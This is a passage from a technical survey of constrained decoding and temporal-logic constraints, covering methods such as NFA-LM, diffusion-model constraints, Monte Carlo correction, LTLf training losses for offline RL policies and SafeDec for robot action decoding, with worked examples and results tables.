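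The test used 500 rules that are difficult for DFAs, such as "one of these keywords appears on both sides of the word 'and'". Each text could have up to 64 tokens, and each system had 256 seconds. The last four rows use Gemma-4-E2B, a small open model. XGrammar is a masking tool. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, rated the compliant texts from 1 to 4.

| Method | Compliant texts | Average time | Quality |
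|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, prompt only | 61.2% | 1.9 s | 2.93 |
| Gemma, prompt only | 45.4% | 1.0 s | 2.70 |
| Gemma with XGrammar | 100% | 2.5 s | 1.84 |
| Gemma with Ctrl-G | 43.4% | 155.6 s | 2.71 |
| Gemma with NFA-LM | 100% | 28.5 s | 2.48 |

These results show that masking can make text worse. In one example, XGrammar wrote a normal sentence about an actress curling her hair, repeated the word "end" 46 times and finally added "and uses" to satisfy the rule. NFA-LM fitted the same words into a second clause. The quality scores for Ctrl-G and the prompted models cover only the rules those models satisfied, so they are not directly comparable with the scores for NFA-LM.

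The guarantee for NFA-LM's overall distribution is weak. It bounds the total variation distance, which measures how far apart two distributions are on a scale from 0 to 1, by n · ε. With 64 tokens and ε = 0.1, the bound is 6.4, so it rules out nothing. The largest error in the estimates was about 0.3% in the 232 cases where the researchers could compute the exact values. Both the bound and the measured errors compare NFA-LM with the exact HMM. As Sun and Meel acknowledge, nothing bounds the difference between the HMM and the language model.

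### Probabilities for nested brackets

For nested structures, SWYB computes the shortest distance to a valid text but not the probability of reaching one. *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models* (Scribner, Vergari and Belle, 2026) gives a polynomial-time method for computing the probability, under the HMM, that the text will comply with a constraint expressed as a deterministic pushdown automaton.

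A program cannot store a probability for every possible stack. With two kinds of bracket, 20 open brackets can form 2²⁰ stacks, or about a million. But a text has to close the innermost bracket before the others. If three brackets are open and n tokens remain, the text first closes the innermost one after some number of tokens u, and then closes the other two in the remaining n − u. The program therefore stores probabilities for single stack symbols and combines them:

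p(stack vW empties in n tokens) = Σᵤ p(v disappears in u tokens) · p(W empties in n − u tokens)

Here v is the top symbol and W is the rest of the stack. The full formula also sums over the states of the automaton and the HMM at the moment v disappears.

There is still little evidence that this works in practice. The researchers' method, PASTA-G, gave the same results as a brute-force calculation, but they tested it only on randomly generated HMMs with two hidden states and sequences of up to ten tokens. They also report that Ctrl-G's running time grew exponentially on sequences with one kind of bracket, but they built its DFA by listing every possible stack. A DFA for one kind of bracket only needs to count how many are open, so the growth comes from their construction, though exponential growth is unavoidable with two or more kinds.

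Scribner and colleagues have not yet connected PASTA-G to a large language model. One obstacle is that the model's tokens do not match the grammar's symbols.

### Diffusion language models

A masked diffusion language model fills in a text over several steps instead of generating it from left to right. Every position starts blank. At each step, the model predicts a distribution over tokens for every position, draws a token from each distribution independently, keeps some of these tokens and blanks out the rest.

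Blocking forbidden tokens one position at a time fails here. Suppose a two-character number must contain exactly one decimal point and one digit, so "1." and ".1" are both valid. The point is allowed in either position, but independent draws can put it in both. In *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata*, Dang and Ermon (2026) instead sample whole texts from

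p(x | current text, α) ∝ p₁(x₁) · p₂(x₂) · … · pₙ(xₙ) · [x satisfies the rule]

where the last factor is 1 or 0. If the model gives "1" a probability of 0.6 in the first position and 0.3 in the second, and gives the point the rest, "1." has a probability of 0.42 and ".1" has 0.12. Independent draws are invalid 46% of the time. The method instead chooses "1." with probability 0.42 / 0.54, about 78%, and ".1" otherwise.

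The calculation is the same backward pass as in Ctrl-G, but it needs no HMM because the diffusion model's own predictions are independent within a step. Sampling is exact at each step if the automaton is a DFA. A nondeterministic automaton makes texts with more accepting paths too likely, but every text still complies. After each step, the program keeps only tokens from a complete valid text, so there is always a valid way to fill the remaining blanks.

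Sampling exactly at each step does not condition the whole model, because the calculation ignores how the sampled tokens affect later predictions. Dang and Ermon describe exact sampling from the complete restricted distribution as intractable.

The first version of the algorithm went through the text position by position and added 114% to the running time. A faster version first draws the automaton state at the middle of the text, then the states at the middle of both halves at once, and so on. It needs about 8 rounds instead of 256 for a text of 256 tokens, and adds only 4% to the running time.

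The table shows accuracy in percent for the model Dream-7B. In greedy mode the program picks the most probable tokens, and in random mode it samples tokens.

| Task | Greedy, free | Greedy, constrained | Random, free | Random, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls in JSON | 63.9 | 71.5 | 22.3 | 69.0 |
| Function calls in Python format | 22.4 | 69.7 | 2.8 | 67.8 |
| 4×4 Sudoku | 36.4 | 92.4 | 4.7 | 91.9 |
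| Reaching a target number | 53.6 | 100 | 35.2 | 100 |
| SQL queries | 52.7 | 53.0 | 15.5 | 52.1 |
| Math word problems | 39.9 | 40.2 | 15.0 | 38.0 |

In greedy mode, the constraint helps mainly where the model gets the format wrong. SQL queries and math problems barely improve. The perfect score for reaching a target number is not evidence of better reasoning, because the automaton accepts only correct calculations that end at the target. The Sudoku result is more informative, since that automaton enforces only the format and the given digits, not the rules of the puzzle.

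Other diffusion models work with continuous vectors instead of blanks. For these, *Continuous Diffusion Models Can Obey Formal Syntax* (2026) computes the expected probability that a DFA accepts the decoded text. For each position, it builds a matrix of the probabilities of moving between DFA states.

### Correcting the distribution by sampling

Monte Carlo methods approximate conditioning by generating several texts and weighting them. They can correct the bias of masking without an HMM. Sequential Monte Carlo works on a set of partial texts, called particles:

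1. It extends every partial text by one token, for example with masking.
2. It gives each text a weight. With masking, this is the total probability that the language model gave to the allowed tokens.
3. It draws a new set from the old one, in proportion to the weights, and repeats.

In the example with A and B, suppose the second token decides whether a text complies. Of 100 partial texts, about 90 start with A and 10 with B. In the second step, each text that starts with A has a weight of 0.01 and each that starts with B has a weight of 1, so the two groups have total weights of about 0.9 and 10. After resampling, about 8% of the texts start with A, as conditioning on compliance requires.

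With only four partial texts, there is a 66% chance that none of them starts with B, and resampling cannot bring B back. The method approaches the correct distribution as the number of partial texts grows, but Zhang and colleagues point out that there is no guarantee of how fast. It also doesn't guarantee compliance unless the extension step does. In the JSON function calls described earlier, masking without a length check produced invalid outputs even with 16 partial texts.

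Other sampling methods make different trade-offs:

- Importance resampling generates complete texts with masking, multiplies the weights from all steps and draws one text in proportion to the result. It also becomes exact only as the number of texts grows, and a few large weights can dominate.
- Markov chain Monte Carlo repeatedly revises a single text and approaches the correct distribution over many revisions. Sun and Meel note that such methods generally come with no guarantee of reaching a chosen accuracy in polynomial time.
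- Adaptive rejection sampling draws a token from the language model, checks it and, if the rule forbids it, removes it and draws again. The result has the same distribution as masking, including its bias, but the program checks only the tokens it draws instead of the whole vocabulary. Lipkin and co-authors, whose 2025 work Dang and colleagues cite, combine this idea with weights to correct the bias.

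An HMM can make sequential Monte Carlo more efficient by proposing better extensions, while the weights correct the HMM's errors. Dang and colleagues tested this by having a model with 8 billion parameters translate 500 questions into SQL. The table shows the percentage of queries that returned the right result.

| Partial texts | Masking | Masking with length check | Extensions guided by an HMM |
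|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.8 | 59.0 | 56.2 |
| 4 | 65.4 | 66.8 | 67.9 |
| 8 | 67.2 | 69.0 | 69.1 |

Using several partial texts mattered more than how the system extended them. With eight partial texts, adding the HMM to the length check barely improved the results. On function calls, generation with the HMM was 3 to 10 times slower than unconstrained generation, depending on the HMM's size.

### Do constraints make answers worse?

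Two studies from 2026 seem to conflict on whether masking harms the content of answers. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues reported in June that it often does, in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*. They tested six language models on TypeScript programming problems, with a checker that blocks tokens leading to syntax or type errors. Each program had a limit of 300 seconds or 1,000 tokens.

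The models solved more problems without constraints in nearly every setting, and never significantly fewer. At low randomness, Qwen-2.5 with 32 billion parameters solved 82.3% of HumanEval problems without constraints and 72.3% with them. Gemma-2 with 9 billion parameters solved 58.4% without constraints and 50.5% with them.

The checker rejects some valid programs because it does not support features such as imports, user-defined types or calls to functions that the program defines later. When a model would otherwise use such a feature, masking pushes it into unlikely code, which may continue until it reaches the time or token limit. In the setting above, at most 3.5% of Qwen's programs ran out of time or tokens, but the gap was 10 points, so most of the loss must come from programs that the model finished but got wrong.

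A second experiment varied how many valid programs a syntax checker accepted. When the checker accepted all of them, masking increased the number of correct solutions by 2.5% for a 32-billion-parameter model and by up to 54% for a 2-billion-parameter one. When the checker rejected some valid programs, masking reduced the number of correct solutions by up to 97%.

In October, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, in *Constrained Decoding*, concluded that masking itself does no harm if the prompt, the expected format and the reasoning before the answer stay the same. Their proof is short. Let Zₜ be the total probability of the allowed tokens at step t on the way to the correct answer. Masking divides the probability of each allowed token by Zₜ, so

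p_masked(correct answer) = p(correct answer) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Zₙ)

Zₜ is never greater than 1, so the probability of the correct answer cannot fall. The proof assumes that the constraint allows the correct answer, but an incomplete checker may reject it. The June and October results are therefore compatible.

Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. In one task, a model had to join the last letters of several names. It reasoned without constraints, and a second model then extracted the answer, either freely or under constraints on the answer's format and possible values. Given the same reasoning, constraining the extraction raised accuracy from 60.7% to 66.1% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 86.8% to 89.9% for Qwen3.5-9B.

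Changing the format had less predictable effects. When Qwen3.5-9B had to put its reasoning inside JSON, its accuracy averaged 77%, with a standard deviation of 27 points across prompts and runs. Nguyen and colleagues argue that earlier studies blamed masking for harm caused by such differences in prompts and formats. Their proof does not cover constraints on the reasoning itself, which can help or hurt depending on what they exclude.

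Even when masking does no harm, it can be much worse than conditioning. Suppose that in the example with A and B, the correct answer is the only text that starts with B. The model writes it 10% of the time without constraints. Masking leaves this at 10%, because it rules out no tokens at any step of that answer, and it turns most of the invalid texts into rare compliant ones that start with A. Conditioning raises the correct answer's probability to 92%.

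Training can reduce this problem by making the model favor compliant texts from the start. Biagiola and colleagues fine-tuned models on programs that their checker accepts. After fine-tuning, 53–73% fewer programs ran out of time, and the gap to free generation narrowed, closing in some cases.

*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning on inputs that aren't paired with correct answers. A frozen copy of the model rewards valid outputs that are probable given the input and from which the input is easy to reconstruct. Across three tasks and models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, this training improved greedy masking by an average of 9.8 points. On two of the tasks it matched or beat sequential Monte Carlo and importance sampling that generated ten times as much text. The method adds no computation when the model is in use, but it needs a separate training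 run, whereas Ctrl-G can switch to a new rule by loading a different DFA.

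## Temporal logic as a training loss: autoregressive policies in reinforcement learning

Ctrl-G leaves the language model unchanged and steers it at every token. A designer can instead put a temporal rule into the training loss, so that the trained model runs without an automaton. *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Ansarifard, Mancanelli et al., 2026) does this for offline reinforcement learning, where an agent uses only a fixed set of recorded trajectories to learn to choose actions that earn reward.

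Trajectory Transformers and Decision Transformers generate trajectories much as a language model generates sentences. A Trajectory Transformer generates the state, action, reward, next state and so on, one token at a time. A Decision Transformer predicts only the actions, given the states so far, the earlier actions and a target return (total reward). Neither takes rules into account unless the designer adds them.

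### Recognizing events in a trajectory

The rule G ¬bomb ∧ F goal means that the agent never enters a cell with a bomb and reaches a goal before the end. A rule about text can refer directly to words the model writes, but a trajectory consists of positions, moves and numbers, with no token for "bomb" or "goal". The designer therefore supplies a function that maps each step to a truth value for every proposition in the rule. In the experiments, this function uses only the agent's position, but it could also use the action.

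During training, the model outputs a probability for each position instead of a single position. If it gives 0.7 to an empty cell and 0.3 to a cell with a bomb, the automaton reads "bomb" with probability 0.3 at that step.

A Decision Transformer does not predict states, so there are none to map. Ansarifard and colleagues explain in the July version of their paper that they train a second network to predict the next state from the current state and action. They compute the loss on the predicted trajectory, which may differ from what would really happen.

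As in text, a special marker ends every trajectory, and the automaton accepts only traces that include it.

### From an automaton to a loss

Training should raise the probability that a trajectory drawn from the model satisfies the rule. Adding up the probabilities of all compliant trajectories is infeasible, so the researchers use a Monte Carlo estimate, averaging the results over sampled trajectories. They make both the samples and the automaton continuous, because a count of compliant samples usually stays the same when the network's weights change slightly and so would not help training.

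Gumbel-Softmax produces the samples by adding random noise to the logarithm of each token's probability, dividing by a temperature and applying a softmax so that the results sum to 1. Suppose the model gives "empty" a probability of 0.6 and "bomb" 0.4, and the noise values are 0.2 and 1.0. At a temperature of 1, the sample is 40% "empty" and 60% "bomb". At 0.1, it is 2% and 98%, which is close to a definite choice but still changes smoothly with the network's output.

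For the automaton, they use DeepDFA, which represents a DFA with matrices and tracks the probability of being in each state. The example rule needs three states. The automaton starts in Searching, moves to Reached at a goal and moves to Failed at a bomb. It never leaves Failed, and it accepts if the end marker arrives while it is in Reached. Here are two sampled trajectories of two steps each:

| Trajectory and step | Neither | Goal | Bomb | Searching | Reached | Failed |
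|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, step 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |
| A, step 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| B, step 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 |
| B, step 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.76 |

For example, trajectory A is in Reached after step 2 with probability 0.9 · 0.8 = 0.72. The estimated probability of satisfying the rule is the average over both trajectories, (0.72 + 0.08) / 2 = 0.40, and the logic loss is −ln 0.40 ≈ 0.92. The full loss combines this with the usual loss for imitating the recorded data:

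L = α · L_logic + (1 − α) · L_data

With α = 0.4 and a data loss of 0.5, the total is 0.4 · 0.92 + 0.6 · 0.5 ≈ 0.67.

The logic loss penalizes rare violations only weakly. If 99% of sampled trajectories comply, the loss is only about 0.01, so a slightly better imitation of the data can outweigh the penalty for the 1% that don't.

### Results on a grid with bombs

The test environment, ColourBomb, is a grid with walls, bombs and goals of several colors. Entering a bomb cell ends the episode with a negative reward, reaching a goal ends it with a positive one, and each step carries a small penalty. The baselines are the same models trained with α = 0. After training, every model picks the most probable token at each step.

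The two versions of the paper report the same results for Trajectory Transformers but different results for Decision Transformers. The table shows the baselines and the best value of α for each rule. "Avoid" stands for G ¬bomb, and "reach" for G ¬bomb ∧ F goal.

| Model | Rule | α | Rule satisfied | Goal reached | Bomb hit | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer, June | either | 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | −1.460 |
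| Decision Transformer, June | either | 0.8 | 100% | 100% | 0% | −0.780 |
| Decision Transformer, July | either | 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | −1.345 |
| Decision Transformer, July | avoid | 0.4 | 100% | 50% | 0% | −1.435 |
| Decision Transformer, July | reach | 0.9 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0.870 |
| Trajectory Transformer | avoid | 0 | 35.3% | 1.8% | 64.7% | −0.929 |
| Trajectory Transformer | avoid | 0.8 | 49.9% | 2.7% | 47.0% | −0.792 |
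| Trajectory Transformer | reach | 0 | 1.8% | 1.8% | 64.7% | −0.929 |
| Trajectory Transformer | reach | 0.1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 65.0% | −0.903 |

The loss can turn a Decision Transformer that always hits a bomb into one that never does, but the evidence is thin. In the June version of the paper, values of α up to 0.4 had no effect, whereas in the July version every value above zero eliminated bomb hits under the "avoid" rule, so an engineer cannot rely on a particular value. The July version mentions three training runs in one place and two in another. Models that always reach a goal without hitting a bomb have a return of −0.780 in the June version and 0.870 in the July version, and the paper does not explain the difference.

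The July results also show why the rule needs its second half. Under "avoid" alone, the agent never hit a bomb, but it reached a goal in only one of the runs, and its return was slightly lower than the baseline's. An agent can satisfy the "avoid" rule, G ¬bomb, by wandering until time runs out, as long as it hits no bomb.

Trajectory Transformers still broke the rules most of the time. Under "reach", more than 95% of trajectories failed, and bomb hits did not fall. Ansarifard and colleagues leave the reason open. This may be because a Trajectory Transformer also predicts its own states, so it can reduce the logic loss by predicting that a dangerous move will end in a safe cell, without changing the move. The data loss discourages such false predictions but does not rule them out.

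### Evaluating the formula without an automaton

In ColourBomb, the designer knows which cells contain bombs. When the states are images, a network may also have to learn to recognize the events. Research on this problem often uses sequences of images, where each sequence has a single label for whether it satisfies a given formula. The individual images have no labels, so the network has to learn what they show from the formula and the sequence labels.

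Earlier methods for this task run an automaton on the network's scores, as DeepDFA does. Andreoni, Buliga and colleagues (2025), in *T-ILR*, instead apply fuzzy connectives to the formula itself. They use the minimum for "and", the maximum for "or" and 1 − a for "not", and work backward from the last step. Here is the calculation for G(a → F b), "every a is followed by a b at the same step or later":

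| Step | a | b | F b | a → F b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

"Always" takes the minimum of the last column, so the formula's degree of truth is 0.7. T-ILR then adds a proposition for the label and requires it to be true exactly when the formula is. Another layer slightly adjusts the scores to satisfy this requirement, and the adjusted score for the label is the prediction.

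In the 2025 experiments, T-ILR was more accurate and much faster than an automaton method by Umili and co-authors. When each image represented one of four symbols and sequences had up to 20 images, T-ILR recognized 60.5% of images after 4.3 minutes of training. The automaton method recognized 25.3%, no better than guessing, and took 44.6 minutes on average, even though the researchers stopped two of its five runs after an hour.

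A year later, many of the same researchers overturned this result in *Time to Reason* (Andreoni, Buliga and colleagues, 2026). They tested T-ILR on harder tasks with three parallel image streams. They also tested two versions of Umili's method (which they call FuzzyA) and NeSyA, which computes exact probabilities with an automaton. Their new system, ∂LTLf, evaluates the formula directly, as T-ILR does, but by default uses the product version of the connectives from Logic Tensor Networks.

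The table shows the percentage of images recognized correctly and the time the logical part took per pass through the training data. The short sequences have 2 to 10 steps, and the ranges cover four combinations of formulas and image datasets.

| Method | Short sequences, 8 kinds of image | Seconds | 200 steps, 4 kinds of image | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∂LTLf | 85.1–92.7% | 0.05–0.07 | 97.7% | 0.008 |
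| FuzzyA, revised | 85.6–92.7% | 2.0–4.9 | 97.8% | 3.7 |
| NeSyA | 83.9–92.7% | 5.1–10.5 | 97.8% | 5.9 |
| FuzzyA, original | 15.9–23.5% | 1.9–4.7 | 22.8% | 3.5 |
| T-ILR | 16.3–23.6% | 0.2–0.5 | 54.8% | 9.3 |

The revised FuzzyA differs from the original mainly in its loss function, yet it recognizes about four times as many images on the short sequences. T-ILR's earlier lead was therefore largely due to a weak baseline, and the automata did not cause the poor accuracy. T-ILR is also slower than the automata on long sequences, and its running time grew 27-fold when the sequences became ten times as long.

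T-ILR's main weakness is its use of the minimum and maximum, which let training adjust only one score at a time. In the example, the result of 0.7 comes entirely from the score for b at step 2. With the product version, every score affects the result. On the short sequences with eight kinds of image, ∂LTLf recognized 89.2% of images on average with the product version and 19.9% with the minimum and maximum. The minimum and maximum version still labelled 86.2% of the sequences correctly, so a network can label most sequences correctly without reliably recognizing the events in them.

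The product version gives the example formula a degree of truth of 0.78. If the scores are independent probabilities, an automaton would compute the exact probability, 0.81. The figures differ because the product treats "a b at this step or later" as independent from one step to the next, although these statements depend on the same future images. This error did not noticeably reduce accuracy in the experiments.

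Avoiding the automaton saves time because the work depends on the size of the formula, not on that of a possibly much larger DFA, and because a GPU can process all steps in parallel for "always" and "eventually". "Until" still has to be computed step by step. On sequences of 200 steps with eight kinds of image and rules that use "until", ∂LTLf took 1.6 seconds, far more than 0.008 seconds but less than FuzzyA's 23.8 and NeSyA's 32.6. It also recognized slightly more images, 95.6% compared with 92.2% for FuzzyA and 95.0% for NeSyA.

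All these experiments classify given sequences. Andreoni and colleagues say that the same calculation could serve as a training loss, but leave this to future work.

### A verified loss and an unverified network

The loss that Chevallier and colleagues verified in Isabelle/HOL also evaluates the formula directly. The formula's basic statements compare numbers, such as a robot's distance from an obstacle, so the loss needs no separate network to recognize events. The statement a ≤ b has a loss of max(a − b, 0), which is zero if the statement is true. "And" takes the larger of two losses and "or" takes the smaller. "Always" therefore takes the largest loss over all steps, and "eventually" takes the smallest.

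Suppose a path must always stay at least 0.1 away from a point, and its distances at three steps are 0.30, 0.08 and 0.20. The losses at those steps are 0, 0.02 and 0, so the path's loss is 0.02.

The maximum has sharp corners where it has no derivative, so training uses a smooth version:

max_γ(a, b) = γ · ln(e^(a/γ) + e^(b/γ))

As γ approaches zero, this approaches the ordinary maximum. The main theorem is that, for any formula and any finite trace, the loss tends to zero as γ does if and only if the trace satisfies the formula. Chevallier and colleagues also proved that their expression for the derivative is correct.

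The theorem describes the limit as γ approaches zero, but training needs a positive γ. Computers also round real numbers, and very small values of γ can make the calculation unstable. The smallest value that gave stable results was 0.005. With this value and 100 steps, a path that stays far from the obstacle has a loss of about 0.005 · ln 101 ≈ 0.0231. If the path enters the forbidden disk by 0.01 at one step, the loss rises only to about 0.0234. A small training loss therefore doesn't prove that a path satisfies the constraint, but a program can check a finished path exactly by setting γ to zero.

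The proof also doesn't establish where training ends up. Chevallier and colleagues trained a network to imitate a demonstrated path while obeying a rule, using the sum of an imitation loss and a logic loss. When the rule was to avoid a disk, the final logic loss was 0.0263, close to the minimum that smoothing allows. Most of the trained paths appear to obey their rules in the published plots, but the researchers warn of slight violations because the two losses conflict. In a simpler setup that adjusted the points of a path directly, training got stuck before the path obeyed a speed limit.

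With no limit on speed, one path jumped across the forbidden disk between two time steps. No recorded point lay inside the disk, so the path satisfied the formula without doing what the designer intended.

Nested rules take a lot of computation in this implementation. The formula for a path that visits four points in order nests "eventually" four times, and evaluating it takes up to t⁴ checks for t time steps, or 100 million for 100 steps. The researchers replaced it with two rules about two points each, which need at most 2t² checks, or 20,000 for 100 steps. The new formula also allows other orders, but the network still produced the intended double loop, probably because it could only generate smooth paths. ∂LTLf avoids this growth in computation without changing the formula, because it stores the value of each subformula at every step instead of recomputing it.

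### What training offers that decoding does not

ABS can guarantee that text follows a rule because the program controls every token, but an agent controls only its actions. Masking a Trajectory Transformer's tokens could ensure that every predicted trajectory avoids bombs, but the agent could still hit a bomb if a move did not end where the model predicted.

Shielding is the usual way to enforce rules while an agent acts. A monitor blocks any action that could lead to an unsafe state. Ansarifard and colleagues say that shielding gives strong guarantees but typically needs an explicit model of the environment and handles only safety rules.

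A training loss can use any LTLf formula, including obligations such as F goal. It can also change decisions long before a violation. Suppose a corridor leads to a goal but is too long for the time limit, while a less obvious route is short enough. A shield against bombs allows both routes, whereas the loss trains the policy toward the one that satisfies the whole formula. After training, the policy no longer needs the automaton or, for a Decision Transformer, the network that predicts states.

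In return, the designer has to retrain the policy for every new rule and choose α by trial and error, and the rule remains a soft constraint. Ansarifard and colleagues suggest combining their loss with constrained decoding. A policy that already favors compliant trajectories would need fewer corrections, but they have not tested the combination or compared their method with shielding.

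## Temporal logic on robot actions: SafeDec

Some robot policies work like language models but generate actions instead of words. At each step, the policy assigns a probability to every action in a short list, such as "move ahead 0.2 meters" or "turn left 30°", and samples one. ABS can block a word because its rules are about words, but a robot's safety rules are usually about where the robot will be, which an action token doesn't specify. *SafeDec* (Kapoor, Ganlath and colleagues, 2025) therefore predicts the position each action would lead to and checks it against the rule before the robot moves. The policy needs no retraining. The first version appeared in September 2025, and an April 2026 revision supports more kinds of rules.

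### Thresholds, deadlines and margins

Signal temporal logic (STL) replaces the propositions of LTLf with inequalities between numbers, such as distance > 1, and its operators can have time limits. For example, F_[0,60] charger means the robot reaches a charger within 60 steps.

STL also gives each path a robustness score, which is positive if the path satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it:

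- For distance > 1, the score is distance − 1.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" and "always" take the lowest score.
- "Or" and "eventually" take the highest.
- For φ U ψ, each moment in the time window gets the lower of two numbers: the score of ψ at that moment and the lowest score of φ up to then. The formula's score is the highest of these results.

T-ILR uses the minimum and maximum in the same way, but its numbers are degrees of truth, while SafeDec's can be physical quantities, such as meters.

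Suppose a robot must stay more than one meter from an obstacle, written G(distance > 1). It drives straight toward the obstacle, and its distances at three steps are 1.5, 1.3 and 1.1 meters. The margins are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, so the path's robustness is 0.1.

The score also measures how much error the path can tolerate. Fainekos and Pappas, who introduced robustness for temporal logic, proved that if a signal satisfies a formula, any signal close enough to it does too. In the example, if the robot's true position is always less than 0.1 meters from the recorded one, the true path also obeys the rule.

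### Removing actions or reweighting them

To predict positions, Kapoor and colleagues use a unicycle model, which tracks only the robot's position (x, z) and heading θ. Moving ahead changes the position to

(x + 0.2 cos θ, z + 0.2 sin θ)

and turning changes only θ. The program adds each predicted position to the path so far and computes the robustness of the result. It then adjusts the action probabilities in one of two ways.

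Hard constrained decoding (HCD) masks every action with a predicted violation. Robustness constrained decoding (RCD) only makes such actions less likely. It adds a bonus to the score z that the policy gives each action before converting scores into probabilities:

new score = z + β · exp(α · r)

Here r is the robustness, and the designer chooses α and β. The table continues the example with made-up policy probabilities and sets α = 1 and β = 10.

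| Action | Policy | Predicted distance | Robustness of path | HCD | RCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move ahead | 80% | 0.9 m | −0.1 | 0% | 35% |
| Turn left | 15% | 1.1 m | 0.1 | 75% | 49% |
| Move back | 5% | 1.3 m | 0.1 | 25% | 16% |

Moving back scores no higher than turning because the score for "always" is the lowest margin along the whole path. With RCD, the robot still has a 35% chance of breaking the rule at this step, so the rule is only a soft constraint. Kapoor and colleagues accept this because the prediction may be slightly wrong, so an action that looks marginally unsafe may be safe.

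### Rules that one step of prediction can enforce

Kapoor and colleagues tested four kinds of rule about regions R of a house:

| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| Never enter a forbidden region | G ¬(R₁ ∨ … ∨ Rₙ) |
| Always stay in an allowed region | G(R₁ ∨ … ∨ Rₙ) |
| Do not enter R₂ before visiting R₁ | G ¬R₂ ∨ (¬R₂ U R₁) |
| After leaving R₀, never return | G(R₀ → G(¬R₀ → G ¬R₀)) |

An earlier version of *SafeDec* checked only the predicted position and supported the first two rules. The last two also depend on where the robot has been, so the revised version checks the whole path.

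All four are safety rules. The third does not require the robot to visit R₁, because the robot can satisfy the rule by staying out of R₂ forever. SafeDec does not support goals such as F charger. This formula is false for every path that has not yet reached a charger, so HCD would remove every action that does not reach one immediately.

Under the unicycle model, HCD always has at least one allowed action under these rules if the path has obeyed them so far, because turning in place leaves the robot's position unchanged. A vehicle that needs several steps to brake cannot stay in place this way, so by the time SafeDec predicts a violation one step ahead, every action may lead to one.

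### Compliance and task success in simulated houses

The researchers tested three existing policies, SPOC, PoliFormer and Flare, in AI2-THOR, a simulator of furnished homes. Each policy receives camera images and an instruction such as "find a mug". The researchers compared SafeDec with a filter that checks each action after the policy chooses it and replaces forbidden ones with a default action, such as turning in place. They ran each policy for 200 episodes per rule and method. The table lists the percentage of episodes that broke the rule, followed by the percentage that completed the task, both averaged over the three policies.

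| Rule | No constraint | Filter | HCD | RCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden regions | 25.2 / 82.3 | 0 / 75.3 | 0 / 77.3 | 12.2 / 80.7 |
| Allowed regions | 27.0 / 81.3 | 0 / 68.7 | 0 / 72.2 | 13.0 / 76.3 |
| Order of visits | 27.0 / 80.7 | 0 / 68.8 | 0 / 72.0 | 8.3 / 77.5 |
| No return | 17.3 / 79.8 | 0 / 69.7 | 0 / 72.3 | 4.7 / 77.2 |

HCD completed more tasks than the filter in all 12 combinations of policy and rule. The differences of 0.5 to 5 points are each small for 200 episodes, but their consistent direction suggests a real advantage. HCD keeps the policy's preferences among the remaining actions, whereas the filter ignores them.

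The success rates make HCD look worse than it is, because they include episodes in which the robot completed the task but broke the rule. With forbidden regions, only 74.8% of unconstrained episodes obeyed the rule, so at most 74.8% both obeyed it and succeeded. With HCD, 77.3% did both. For RCD, the published averages only show that this share is between 68.5% and 80.7%, so it is unclear whether RCD is better than HCD by this measure.

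The best β for RCD depends on the policy. Raising it to 10 improved both compliance and task success for PoliFormer, but raising it further improved only compliance. Every increase reduced task success for Flare.

Evaluating the formulas took about 10 microseconds per step, so the checks hardly delay the robot.

Kapoor and colleagues also added SafeDec to SafeVLA, a policy trained to avoid unsafe behavior using reinforcement learning with explicit safety costs. On rules about fragile and dangerous objects, HCD reduced the average cost from 0.205 to 0.015 and task success from 86.5% to 82.0%. With RCD, the cost was 0.060 and task success was 86.0%. Some cost may have remained under HCD because the formulas didn't cover everything the benchmark penalizes, or because some predictions were wrong.

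### Wrong predictions and wrong maps

HCD guarantees compliance only if the robot moves as the model predicts. The SafeDec paper tests this assumption by adding zero-mean random errors with a standard deviation of 0.01 meters for movements and 1° for turns, about 5% of a forward step and 3% of a turn. Compliance with HCD fell from 100% to between 95.5% and 97.0%, depending on the policy. With RCD, it fell by 2 to 5 percentage points.

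A designer could add a buffer by requiring a distance of 1.05 meters instead of 1. The original 1-meter rule would then hold as long as each position error stayed below 0.05 meters. The random errors in this test have no upper limit, so a buffer would make violations rarer but not impossible.

SafeDec also needs the locations of the robot and the regions. In the experiments, the program generated the forbidden regions itself and used their exact coordinates, so the noise test did not cover perception errors. If a map places an obstacle 0.3 meters too far away, a robot that seems to be 1.1 meters from it may be only 0.8 meters away, and the check would find no violation. The SafeDec blog post *Constrained Decoding for Robot Foundation Models* mentions the rule "avoid entering the bedroom while carrying food". To enforce it, a robot would also have to recognize food, and it could break the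 rule if it failed to detect the food it was carrying.

The check covers only the robot's position at the end of each step. A robot moving 0.2 meters at a time could therefore cut across the corner of a forbidden square without ending a step inside it, just as the path in Chevallier and colleagues' experiment jumped across a disk.

If an error carries the robot into a forbidden region, HCD as defined has no action left, because the path already contains a violation and every continuation of it breaks the rule. Kapoor and colleagues do not specify what the robot should do then. RCD can continue, but it does not necessarily guide the robot out. If the robot in the example has come within 0.9 meters of the obstacle, turning and moving back both give the path a robustness of −0.1, so RCD does not favor moving back. The earlier version would have favored it because it scored only the next position.

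### Goals with deadlines

*Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (Yüksel and Aksaray, 2026) extends the approach to goals by adding a second policy whose only purpose is to satisfy the formula. For each candidate action, the program simulates the action and then lets the second policy control the simulated robot until the deadline. It masks the action if the complete path doesn't satisfy the formula.

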